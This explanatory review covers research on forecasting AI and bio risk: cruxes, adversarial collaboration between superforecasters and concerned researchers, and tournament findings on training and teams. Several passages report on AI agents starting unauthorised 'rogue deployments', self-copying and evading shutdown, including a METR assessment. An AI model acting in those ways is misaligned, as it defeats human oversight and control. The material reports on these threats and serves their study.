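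The gap is expected to narrow only because the calculation also gives weight to Blake, who thinks the capabilities are less likely to appear. If it used only Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points, because Yael can't expect to move up or down on average. The crux is convergent mainly because Yael will probably be reassured. If the capabilities do appear, the pair will end up further apart in percentage points, with Yael more worried and Blake hardly affected.

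### What made a good crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more, some of which were fuller versions of earlier ones. The table shows median results for some of the questions.

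| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Percent of maximum VOI, concerned | Percent of maximum VOI, sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds the dangerous capabilities | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
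| World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |

Near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that 4% growth had happened before without AI. The more extreme growth question was very informative for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would indicate more danger, eight thought less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI productive enough to cause such growth would be powerful and therefore dangerous, and others that people must have learned to control the AI.

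Each group's most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is sensible if those people would have good reasons, but it doesn't much help anyone looking for evidence now. It can also widen the disagreement between the groups. Most sceptics said they would ignore it if safety researchers changed their minds. The researchers will most likely not halve their risk estimates, which would leave the concerned group slightly more worried and the sceptics unmoved.

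The rankings are rough. Only a few questions kept their places when Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled their 11 participants on each side. The median participant's own best question was worth 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics, but those figures are probably too high, because the highest of 37 hasty estimates tends to be high partly by chance.

The participants also considered one crux at a time. Several surprises together might move them much more than any single one, but nobody asked them about combinations. Adding up the separate scores wouldn't give the combined effect, because many of the events would tend to happen together.

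### Where the main crux stands

The evaluator question doesn't close until the end of 2030, but newer evidence bears on it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, assesses the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

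The agents were therefore close to some of what the crux requires but fell short on evading shutdown. They were also much better at engineering than at stealth or anticipating an opponent, both of which would help an AI survive a shutdown attempt. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. At the end of 2026, the crux is best regarded as open but considerably closer to a yes than in 2023. The median sceptic's 1% chance of a yes already looks far too low.

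Blake and Yael could both accept a yes and still have very different ideas of what the AI can do, because the question requires models to resist attempts to shut them down but doesn't say how determined those attempts must be. Surviving the deletion of one copy is much easier than surviving a coordinated search by several companies. The rules leave the standard to the evaluator and call for an expert panel if evaluators disagree.

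### Getting better questions from interviews

Perhaps the participants hadn't thought of the right questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a more systematic way of finding them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for an event by an early date, such as 2030, that would significantly change that probability. The event had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewer then asked them to assume it had happened and name a further event by a later date, such as 2050, and so on. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the risk changes if an event occurs.

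The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. They asked eight forecasters (seven official superforecasters and one with a comparable record) how likely each event was and how it would affect their forecast of extinction. Finally, they compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

For questions due to settle in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones from the platforms (p = .025, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two kinds were equally informative). For questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten platform questions.

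The result is encouraging, but the comparison was easy to win because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and few are trying to learn about extinction in 2100. The eight judges were also fairly sceptical about AI risk, and McCaslin and colleagues found signs that experts preferred different questions. Experts cared more about whether researchers had made advanced AI pursue its intended goals, while superforecasters cared more about concrete harm.

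The highest-scoring question, at 6.34% of the maximum, was whether by 2050 AI would have caused large-scale deaths and met with an ineffectual response. The best question from the platforms scored 0.28%. Mass deaths would unsurprisingly be informative about extinction, but they would be a very late warning. VOI doesn't account for how early a warning comes, so anyone choosing questions for a government would have to consider timing separately.

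### Whether people update as they say they will

Both VOI and VOD assume that people can predict their own reactions. If a forecaster says they would move to 6.2% but would move only to 20%, the crux is much weaker than it looks. The 2023 project gives several reasons to doubt that people can make these predictions accurately.

The question about two AI disasters gave the most striking result. Concerned participants started with a median 25% chance of catastrophe. After about ten minutes' thought, their median forecast if the disasters happened was 37%. When the group spent about an hour on a fuller version of the question, the median was 17%, so the same event now lowered their estimate instead of raising it. Individual answers to the fuller version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median is unstable, but that does not count in the method's favour.

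Concerned participants also said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts. Yet six of them lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of the six cited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public. One went from 60% to 30%. They may have been reacting to a broad change in attitudes that no single policy question captured, but that would still make the questions less useful for predicting their views.

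Conditional forecasts are difficult partly because they can mean two things. A forecaster might imagine today's world with one fact changed, or might ask what else would probably be true if the event happened. For example, a strict AI law could reduce the danger, but it could also be a sign that something alarming had prompted it. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered in the second way. That is the right way to calculate the value of information, but it requires people to imagine a whole future in a few minutes.

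Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments by early 2026. To be consistent, a single forecaster who gave both numbers would have to think that result at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

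Most participants expected AI to reach that threshold after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts accurately described how they would react, the news should have raised their estimates about fivefold.

A separate survey provides indirect evidence of what happened instead. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for a project that began in August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists on the test. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the event was defined slightly more broadly, to include outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The evidence is indirect because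 the two surveys had different samples and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. Others may have decided, once a model passed the test, that passing it mattered less than they had thought. But the forecast is what one would expect if people overstate how much a future milestone will alarm them.

The same survey also followed respondents through a surprising result, from a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Some had language models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. The median respondent predicted that 27% of those with language models would complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of the others. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference was not significant.

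Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents forecast again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, which was the sensible direction, and nine raised it. The other 30 left it unchanged, although the result had surprised most respondents. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues had also shown respondents one another's forecasts, so the trial may not account for all of the change. The counts of who raised or lowered their estimate don't show whether people changed their estimates as much as they had said they would.

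A proper test would compare each person's stated conditional forecast with the forecast they give once they know the answer. It would also need to separate the effect of the answer from everything else that happened in the meantime. Researchers could do this if the question is about the result of an unpublished trial. They could tell a randomly chosen half of the forecasters the result, ask everyone for a new forecast on the same day, and check whether the difference between the halves matches the change they had predicted in their own forecasts.

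## Opponents working together on AI risk forecasts

The 22 people behind those cruxes were taking part in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents jointly design the tests or questions that bear on their dispute. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, pioneered the method. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, he had grown frustrated with scholars who talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. Tetlock and the psychologist Cory Clark have since become its main promoters. Put together, their versions have five steps:

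1. Each side describes the other's view in terms the other accepts as fair.
2. The two sides work out exactly where they disagree.
3. Before anyone sees new data, they agree which results would move each side towards the other.
4. They gather the data together, with a neutral referee to handle disputes.
5. They publish the results jointly, whichever side the results favour.

The third step is the main safeguard against excuses. A scientist who has said in writing that a result would count against a theory can't easily dismiss that result as irrelevant later.

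### The method's record in science

Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published an early example of this kind of collaboration in 2001. People often judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if people estimated how many women in a group were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and Kahneman doubted it. With Mellers as referee, they agreed on experiments and ran them, but Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about how to explain the results.

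A much larger test appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed in advance on conflicting predictions about brain activity, and a consortium checked them in 256 people. One theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, and the other predicted a burst of activity at the front when an image disappeared. The researchers found little sign of either, and neither camp gave up its theory.

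The need to agree on a test may be part of the problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a different collaboration on consciousness, explains that every theory has to make a prediction about the test. The test chosen can therefore be peripheral to the theories, so that supporters predict its result with little confidence and can be wrong without giving up their theory. Forecasters face the same difficulty when they look for a question about 2030 that bears on the year 2100.

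Opponents who work together sometimes find that each side was partly right. Bowes and colleagues (2025) studied 6,181 Americans to test three rival hypotheses about political ideology and people's reluctance to update on evidence. They subtitled their paper "The Answer Depends on the Question".

The most encouraging recent case is Mellers, Yuan and colleagues' *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026). Two camps disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted the camps' competing claims and drafted possible experiments, which the researchers refined into two studies. People overestimated even more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their own community. After seeing this, the camps moved closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses. The study had no comparison with an ordinary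 adversarial collaboration, so the AI may have contributed little to the convergence, though the camps did have new data to react to.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scholars about their experience of adversarial collaboration. Of 29 respondents from 13 projects, about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much: "They just open them a little wider." Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the results were better. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because only 29 of the 87 people contacted responded, and none of them had been in a collaboration that collapsed.

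### The 2023 project on AI risk

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a project to find out why a forecasting tournament the year before had left experts and superforecasters so far apart on the danger from AI. They reported it in 2024 and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The study's researchers recruited 11 sceptics from that tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. All had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The study's researchers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

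The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk. Over eight weeks, everyone wrote forecasts, explained them on a private forum and argued about them. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in when forum threads turned combative. Most sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

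| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' forecasts barely changed, though their median rose and their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs.

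The discussion may have had little to do with this apparent mild convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and the three participants who credited the political reaction to AI went from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. Those drops make up about three quarters of the fall in the group's mean. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. The project could still have contributed, because the participant who went from 21% to 18% credited "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which eight weeks of argument might well encourage.

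The strict definition of catastrophe explains some of the gap between the groups, but not most of it. Many sceptics thought killing everybody would be extremely hard. But when asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic still said 1%, and the median concerned participant said 32%.

### Whether the groups understood each other

After the 2022 tournament, the writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments for AI risk before. If poor engagement explained the disagreement, more time with good opponents should have reduced it.

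At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's list of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' own. Both groups listed the arguments that extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and that people would probably bring dangerous AI under control. The sceptics could also explain why the concerned group worried about rapid progress, careless companies and the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

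The sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out one argument, that survival would need many things to go right. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed the omission and pointed out that this argument came first on the concerned group's own list. The argument is important because it reverses the sceptics' favourite one. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making it in the survey, so the sceptics may have just picked other arguments.

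Kahneman's method would have let each side judge whether the other had described it fairly. Here the researchers compared the lists themselves and never asked participants whether their opponents understood them. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some complained of being misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can repeat an argument correctly without seriously considering that it might be true.

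### Expectations for 2030

The groups might have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. If so, their forecasts should have converged when both assumed the same event. The table gives each group's median answers for five events that could happen by 2030.

| Event | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
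|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The computing power needed for a top result falls a hundredfold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
| An AI writes better AI software and deploys it, both without permission | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
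| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |

The groups expected different things. Their forecasts for compulsory testing were 70 points apart, for example, but learning the outcome wouldn't have changed either group's median forecast of catastrophe. After any of the first four events, their catastrophe forecasts would still be at least 20 points apart. Only the last event, the discovery of a theoretical way to make AI reliably pursue the intended goals, would bring them within two points, and both groups thought it very unlikely.

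This is fairly good evidence that no single near-term event explains the disagreement, though a combination still might.

### The next thousand years

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, which the survey defined as AI that outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields. The median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

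The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies or governments might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The concerned group replied that AI could act through people and computer networks without needing robots, and that AI researchers could speed up further progress. Kim, a sceptic writing under a pseudonym, objected that books, trucks and computer chips had all helped people make more of the same without causing explosive growth. Kim added that AI companies could already hire many more clever people but hadn't because of the cost. Xander, from the concerned group, answered that the number of people inventing things had always limited growth, and that digital minds would remove that limit. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed over a similar question three years later.

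A participant suggested a survey on a wider range of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or wellbeing in the median country falling below 4 on a ten-point scale, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–22.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
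| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the figures that Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise, a 40% chance of severe harm for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Adding up the other rows gives about 39% and 40%, because medians of separate answers needn't add up to 100%. The two groups' totals are similar either way, which suggests that much of the dispute is about timing.

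But the two groups may fear different outcomes, even though their totals are similar. In the detailed forecasts for the period before 2100, the concerned group's medians for severe harm add up to 23.5 points, of which extinction accounts for 15.5. The sceptics' medians add up to 7.6 points, of which extinction accounts for less than 0.1, and most of the rest is misery without mass death. Nobody asked for the same breakdown after 2100, so the later harms the sceptics expect might also be mostly survivable. The concerned group was also more hopeful about the best case. It gave a 38% chance that powerful AI would be in use by 2100 with median wellbeing above 8, compared with the sceptics' 13.5%.

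### Different habits of reasoning

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about how to reason in general, not only about AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of events seldom happen as predicted. Concerned participants tended to distrust historical frequencies as a guide to something this new, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species.

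Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics ask what would have to happen for humanity to die out, while the concerned ask what would have to happen for it to survive. If extinction takes five steps, each 25% likely once the previous ones have happened, its probability is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%. If survival takes five successes, each 96% likely, the probability of failure is $1 - 0.96^5$, or about 18%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, although neither set of assumptions sounds extreme. A forecaster could usefully do the calculation both ways and ask why the answers differ.

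The evidence for this explanation is mostly quotations and the researchers' impressions. Another reader of the institute's summary objected that trusting long theoretical arguments counts as a general worldview only if the concerned group also trusts them on other subjects. Otherwise, the group might be making an exception for an idea they like. A third reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, however they usually reason. Researchers could check by asking both groups to consider an unrelated dispute, but Rosenberg and colleagues left that for later work.

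*Why They Disagree* (2025), a different kind of study, offers some support. It mapped the arguments that leading AI optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and also found that they differed mainly in their causal models, forecasts and ideas of intelligence and control, and less in their moral views. But the arguments people make in public may not be their actual reasons for holding a view.

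The project had mixed success by the three tests of a clarified disagreement. Participants could mostly restate each other's reasons, but the two groups' most informative questions hardly overlapped, and no one will know until about 2030 whether they update as they said they would. Even a partial account of the disagreement has some use. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates often assume these risks are large enough to matter without anybody stating the underlying forecast.

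### What the design could and couldn't test

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed. This suits a study of why people disagree, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often discussion changes minds. The sceptics had also just come from a tournament that rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, so they were probably people whom such arguments don't easily persuade. But people with extreme forecasts often give slightly less extreme ones when they answer again, so the gap could narrow slightly without any discussion.

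The sceptics also spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group. They did extra reading and questioned outside experts on AI risk, while the concerned group had no equivalent course in forecasting. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for danger would persuade sceptics than of the reverse, so the sceptics' lack of movement is its more informative result.

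Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended concerned participants and some of the sceptics' reading. The funder might even have preferred to see the sceptics persuaded, but they weren't. Staff recommendations were a reasonable way to find people who could present the case well, but the concerned group came largely from one intellectual community. The sceptics were mostly generalists, so the project can't show what would happen if AI researchers who fear catastrophe spent eight weeks with AI researchers who don't.

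The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. The researchers could have asked similar people for forecasts in April and June without having them discuss the topic in between. If this group's median had also fallen from 25% to 20%, the news would have been enough to explain the change. The researchers would also have needed more participants, since one person's drop from 60% to 30% accounts for over half of the fall in the concerned group's mean.

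Nobody could yet score the forecasts that mattered most, those for 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Most of the project's shorter-term questions settle by 2030, and the group that does better on them will have earned some extra trust, but it is uncertain how much of that trust should extend to its forecasts for 2100.

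### Stubbornness or different starting points

People who argue for eight weeks and hardly change their views aren't necessarily stubborn. They may have started with different probabilities, or priors, and people with different priors can reason perfectly and still end up far apart. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann rules out disagreement only when priors are the same. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains it, the people must also be rational, know each other's current probabilities, and know each other to be rational.

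Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster at 25% see the same alarming evidence, and agree that it is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic moves to 1% and the concerned forecaster to 77%. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 76, even though they agree about what the evidence means. To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333, and evidence that strong rarely comes up in a conversation.

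An informed opponent's opinion is itself evidence, so this doesn't excuse every disagreement. One commenter on the institute's summary thought the concerned group should have taken the result as a warning. He argued that if a long argument about the future doesn't persuade clever people with excellent records, it probably isn't good enough. He added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, since being right would make them some of the most important people in history.

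The sceptics' forecasting records are a weaker reason to defer to them than he suggests. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) found in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts forecasting 25 years ahead can still beat simple extrapolation on some topics, but are much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead. Neither group had a record on anything like human extinction by 2100.

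Different priors seem to explain the result somewhat better than stubbornness. Several concerned participants lowered their forecasts when governments paid more attention to AI, which they would have had little reason to do if they were only defending a position. But a prior can come from loyalty or wishful thinking, and discussion alone can't reveal its source. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools stake their reputations on negotiated public commitments about how far each outcome should change their views, and that scorecards record whether they keep them. A forecaster who merely had a different prior would update by the agreed amount when the outcome arrived, instead of finding an excuse as a stubborn one would.

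### Why agreement would not show accuracy

If both groups had finished at 5%, the project would have looked like a success, but the forecast might have been no better. People also converge because they are tired, want to be polite or find one opponent especially articulate.

Convergence can improve forecasters' scores even when nobody has learned anything, for the same reason that averaging two of one's own forecasts can. If one forecaster says 10%, another says 50% and both move to 30%, their average Brier score improves by 0.04, the square of half the gap between their original forecasts, whether or not the event happens. But a reader who had averaged the original forecasts would already have 30%, so the agreement gives that reader no better forecast.

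A fair test would therefore use questions with known answers and compare the forecasts people make after a discussion with the plain average of their forecasts before it. Rahman and colleagues came closer to this with their debates about COVID-19, because they knew which claims were true. Forecasting tournaments go further, since their organisers can assign hundreds of people to work alone or together and score them all on the same events.

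## What forecasting tournaments show about training, teams and argument

The organisers of a forecasting tournament can randomly choose who receives training or joins a team, then score everyone's probabilities once the outcomes are known. The best-known experiments of this kind come from a 2011–2015 tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five university-based groups competed, and the winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Tetlock and Mellers.

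### How the tournament worked

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. Volunteers with university degrees forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts at any time. The project scored each person's current forecast every day and averaged the results. People chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each score with the average for the same question to keep anyone from looking skilled by picking easy ones.

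The project used the original Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question, this score is twice the version defined earlier, so the project's scores below are half the published ones.

One question from 2011 shows why a tournament needs many questions. Forecasters had to estimate the probability of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of 15% and 19%, respectively, would have earned about the same scores. The teams' lower probability may still have been more reasonable,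 but a single question isn't enough to tell.

### An hour of training

In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to one of two 45-minute courses or to no training. The probability course taught people to find out how often similar events had happened, average estimates from sources such as polls and expert panels, and watch for overconfidence and other biases. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and make sure the probabilities of competing outcomes didn't add up to more than 100%. From the second year, the project combined the two courses and kept revising the material.

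Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report the results for all four years.

| Year | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 (either course) | 10–11% |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

The gains from training were about 0.3 to 0.6 of the standard deviation between forecasters, which is a lot for less than an hour's work. Training improved calibration and also helped people distinguish events that happened from those that didn't, so it did more than make them cautious. Having taken part in an earlier year made no significant difference.

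Chang and colleagues left out people who had answered 30 questions or fewer. This could have exaggerated the benefit of training if training led weak forecasters to drop out. But Mellers and colleagues kept almost everyone in their first-year analysis and also found a significant improvement, so the exclusion probably doesn't explain the result.

### Teams

The project also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 whose members could share news and criticise one another's reasons. The table shows Mellers and colleagues' first-year scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question.

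| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.195 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| In a team | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.15 |

People's scores can improve simply because they move towards one another's forecasts, and the middle row helps separate that effect from the other effects of working in a team. Among untrained people, seeing others' forecasts improved scores by only 0.005, while joining a team improved them by 0.035. Team members therefore seem to have gained something from one another besides the forecasts.

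The teams' advantage may not have come from argument. Team members could also share information and encourage one another, and they received extra training in standards of evidence and constructive criticism. People who commented more were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2, but keen forecasters might comment and research more. The researchers also compared individuals' scores, so the result doesn't show that a team beats the simple average of forecasts from the same number of people working alone.

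In the second year, the project put the 60 best forecasters, the first superforecasters, into five teams of their own. They scored 0.095 in the middle two weeks, compared with 0.14 for ordinary teams with probability training. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams. No equally good forecasters worked alone, so it is impossible to say how much of the superforecasters' success came from talent and how much from working together.

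### Combining the forecasts

Aggregation doesn't need random assignment, because researchers can score the same forecasts before and after combining them. The project's best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts, and pushed the result away from 50%, a step known as extremizing. A simple version works with odds:

$$\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \left[\prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}\right]^{a}$$

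Here $p_i$ is one person's probability, $w_i$ is that person's weight, the weights add up to 1, and $a$ is greater than 1. Suppose three equally weighted people give probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, which multiply to 14. The cube root gives combined odds of 2.41, or a probability of 71%. With $a = 1.5$, the combined odds rise to 3.74, or a probability of 79%.

The last step makes sense if the three people know different things, because someone who knew everything they know would be more confident than any one of them. If they have all read the same article, the step makes the combined forecast overconfident. In this example, moving from 71% to 79% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 75% of the time.

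*Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's lead over the simple average of the crowd to a combination of training, teams and markets with incentives for rigorous thinking, groups of superforecasters, and better algorithms. We therefore can't infer from the size of that lead how much aggregation contributed. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) does offer some evidence for weighting. It cites an earlier finding that combined forecasts beat prediction markets when an algorithm gave more weight to people with good records.

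### Whether anyone tested the advice about contrary evidence

Mellers and colleagues listed Koriat's experiment, which asked people for reasons against their own answers, among the promising ways to improve judgment. Their probability training warned about confirmation bias, but only as one of several traps. Nobody compared people who took the full course with people who took it without that warning.

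Scenario training came closer to being a disconfirmation practice. Chang and colleagues summarize it as "QUEST": question views, use plausible best and worst cases, explore assumptions, consider several of them, and take heed of biases. They describe it as very similar to training that intelligence analysts already received. In their sample, it worked as well as probability training. In Mellers and colleagues' larger sample, it worked better than no training but significantly worse than probability training, and in the middle two weeks it made no difference to people working alone or in teams.

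This is encouraging for the general approach, but the course also taught the rules of probability and warned people against predicting too much change. Either of those could have produced the gain.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in an explanation. The scores below are relative to other forecasts on the same question, and lower scores are better.

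| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes (how often similar events happen) | 580 | 0.17 |
| Any principle | 4,627 | 0.42 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |

The poor score for considering other perspectives doesn't show that the practice makes forecasts worse. The principle was mainly about other political viewpoints, and people may have turned to it when they were already confused. Chang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the very poor score for post-mortems, since people usually conduct them after a forecast has gone wrong. The good score for comparison classes is also only a correlation. Chang and colleagues leave testing each principle separately to later research.

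### Habits of accurate forecasters

Much of the popular advice drawn from the tournament is based on the traits of good forecasters, not on practices the researchers assigned. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes the best forecasters as open-minded, good at spotting patterns and knowledgeable about geopolitics. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a later tournament too.

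The trait most relevant to disconfirmation is actively open-minded thinking, which researchers measure with a questionnaire about how willing people are to consider evidence against their beliefs. Among 382 forecasters with complete data, Atanasov and colleagues found no significant link between this trait and accuracy after controlling for intelligence, political knowledge, training and updating habits. But open-minded people updated more often, and frequent updaters were more accurate. If open-mindedness helps by making people update more often, controlling for updating would hide part of its benefit.

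The size of updates was a better guide to accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues divided 515 forecasters into four groups by how often and how far they changed their forecasts. Those who made small, frequent changes were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.146, than those who made large, infrequent ones, who averaged 0.216. People who often re-entered the same forecast also tended to do worse, even though this took effort.

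Small updates were mostly a sign that the first forecast had been good and needed little correction, and the researchers' simulations suggest that deliberately making smaller updates would not help. Shrinking everyone's updates by up to 30% would have worsened the scores of their final forecasts by up to 4%. Enlarging them by 20–30% would have improved those scores by only 0.3%, and 65% of forecasters would have benefited from larger updates.

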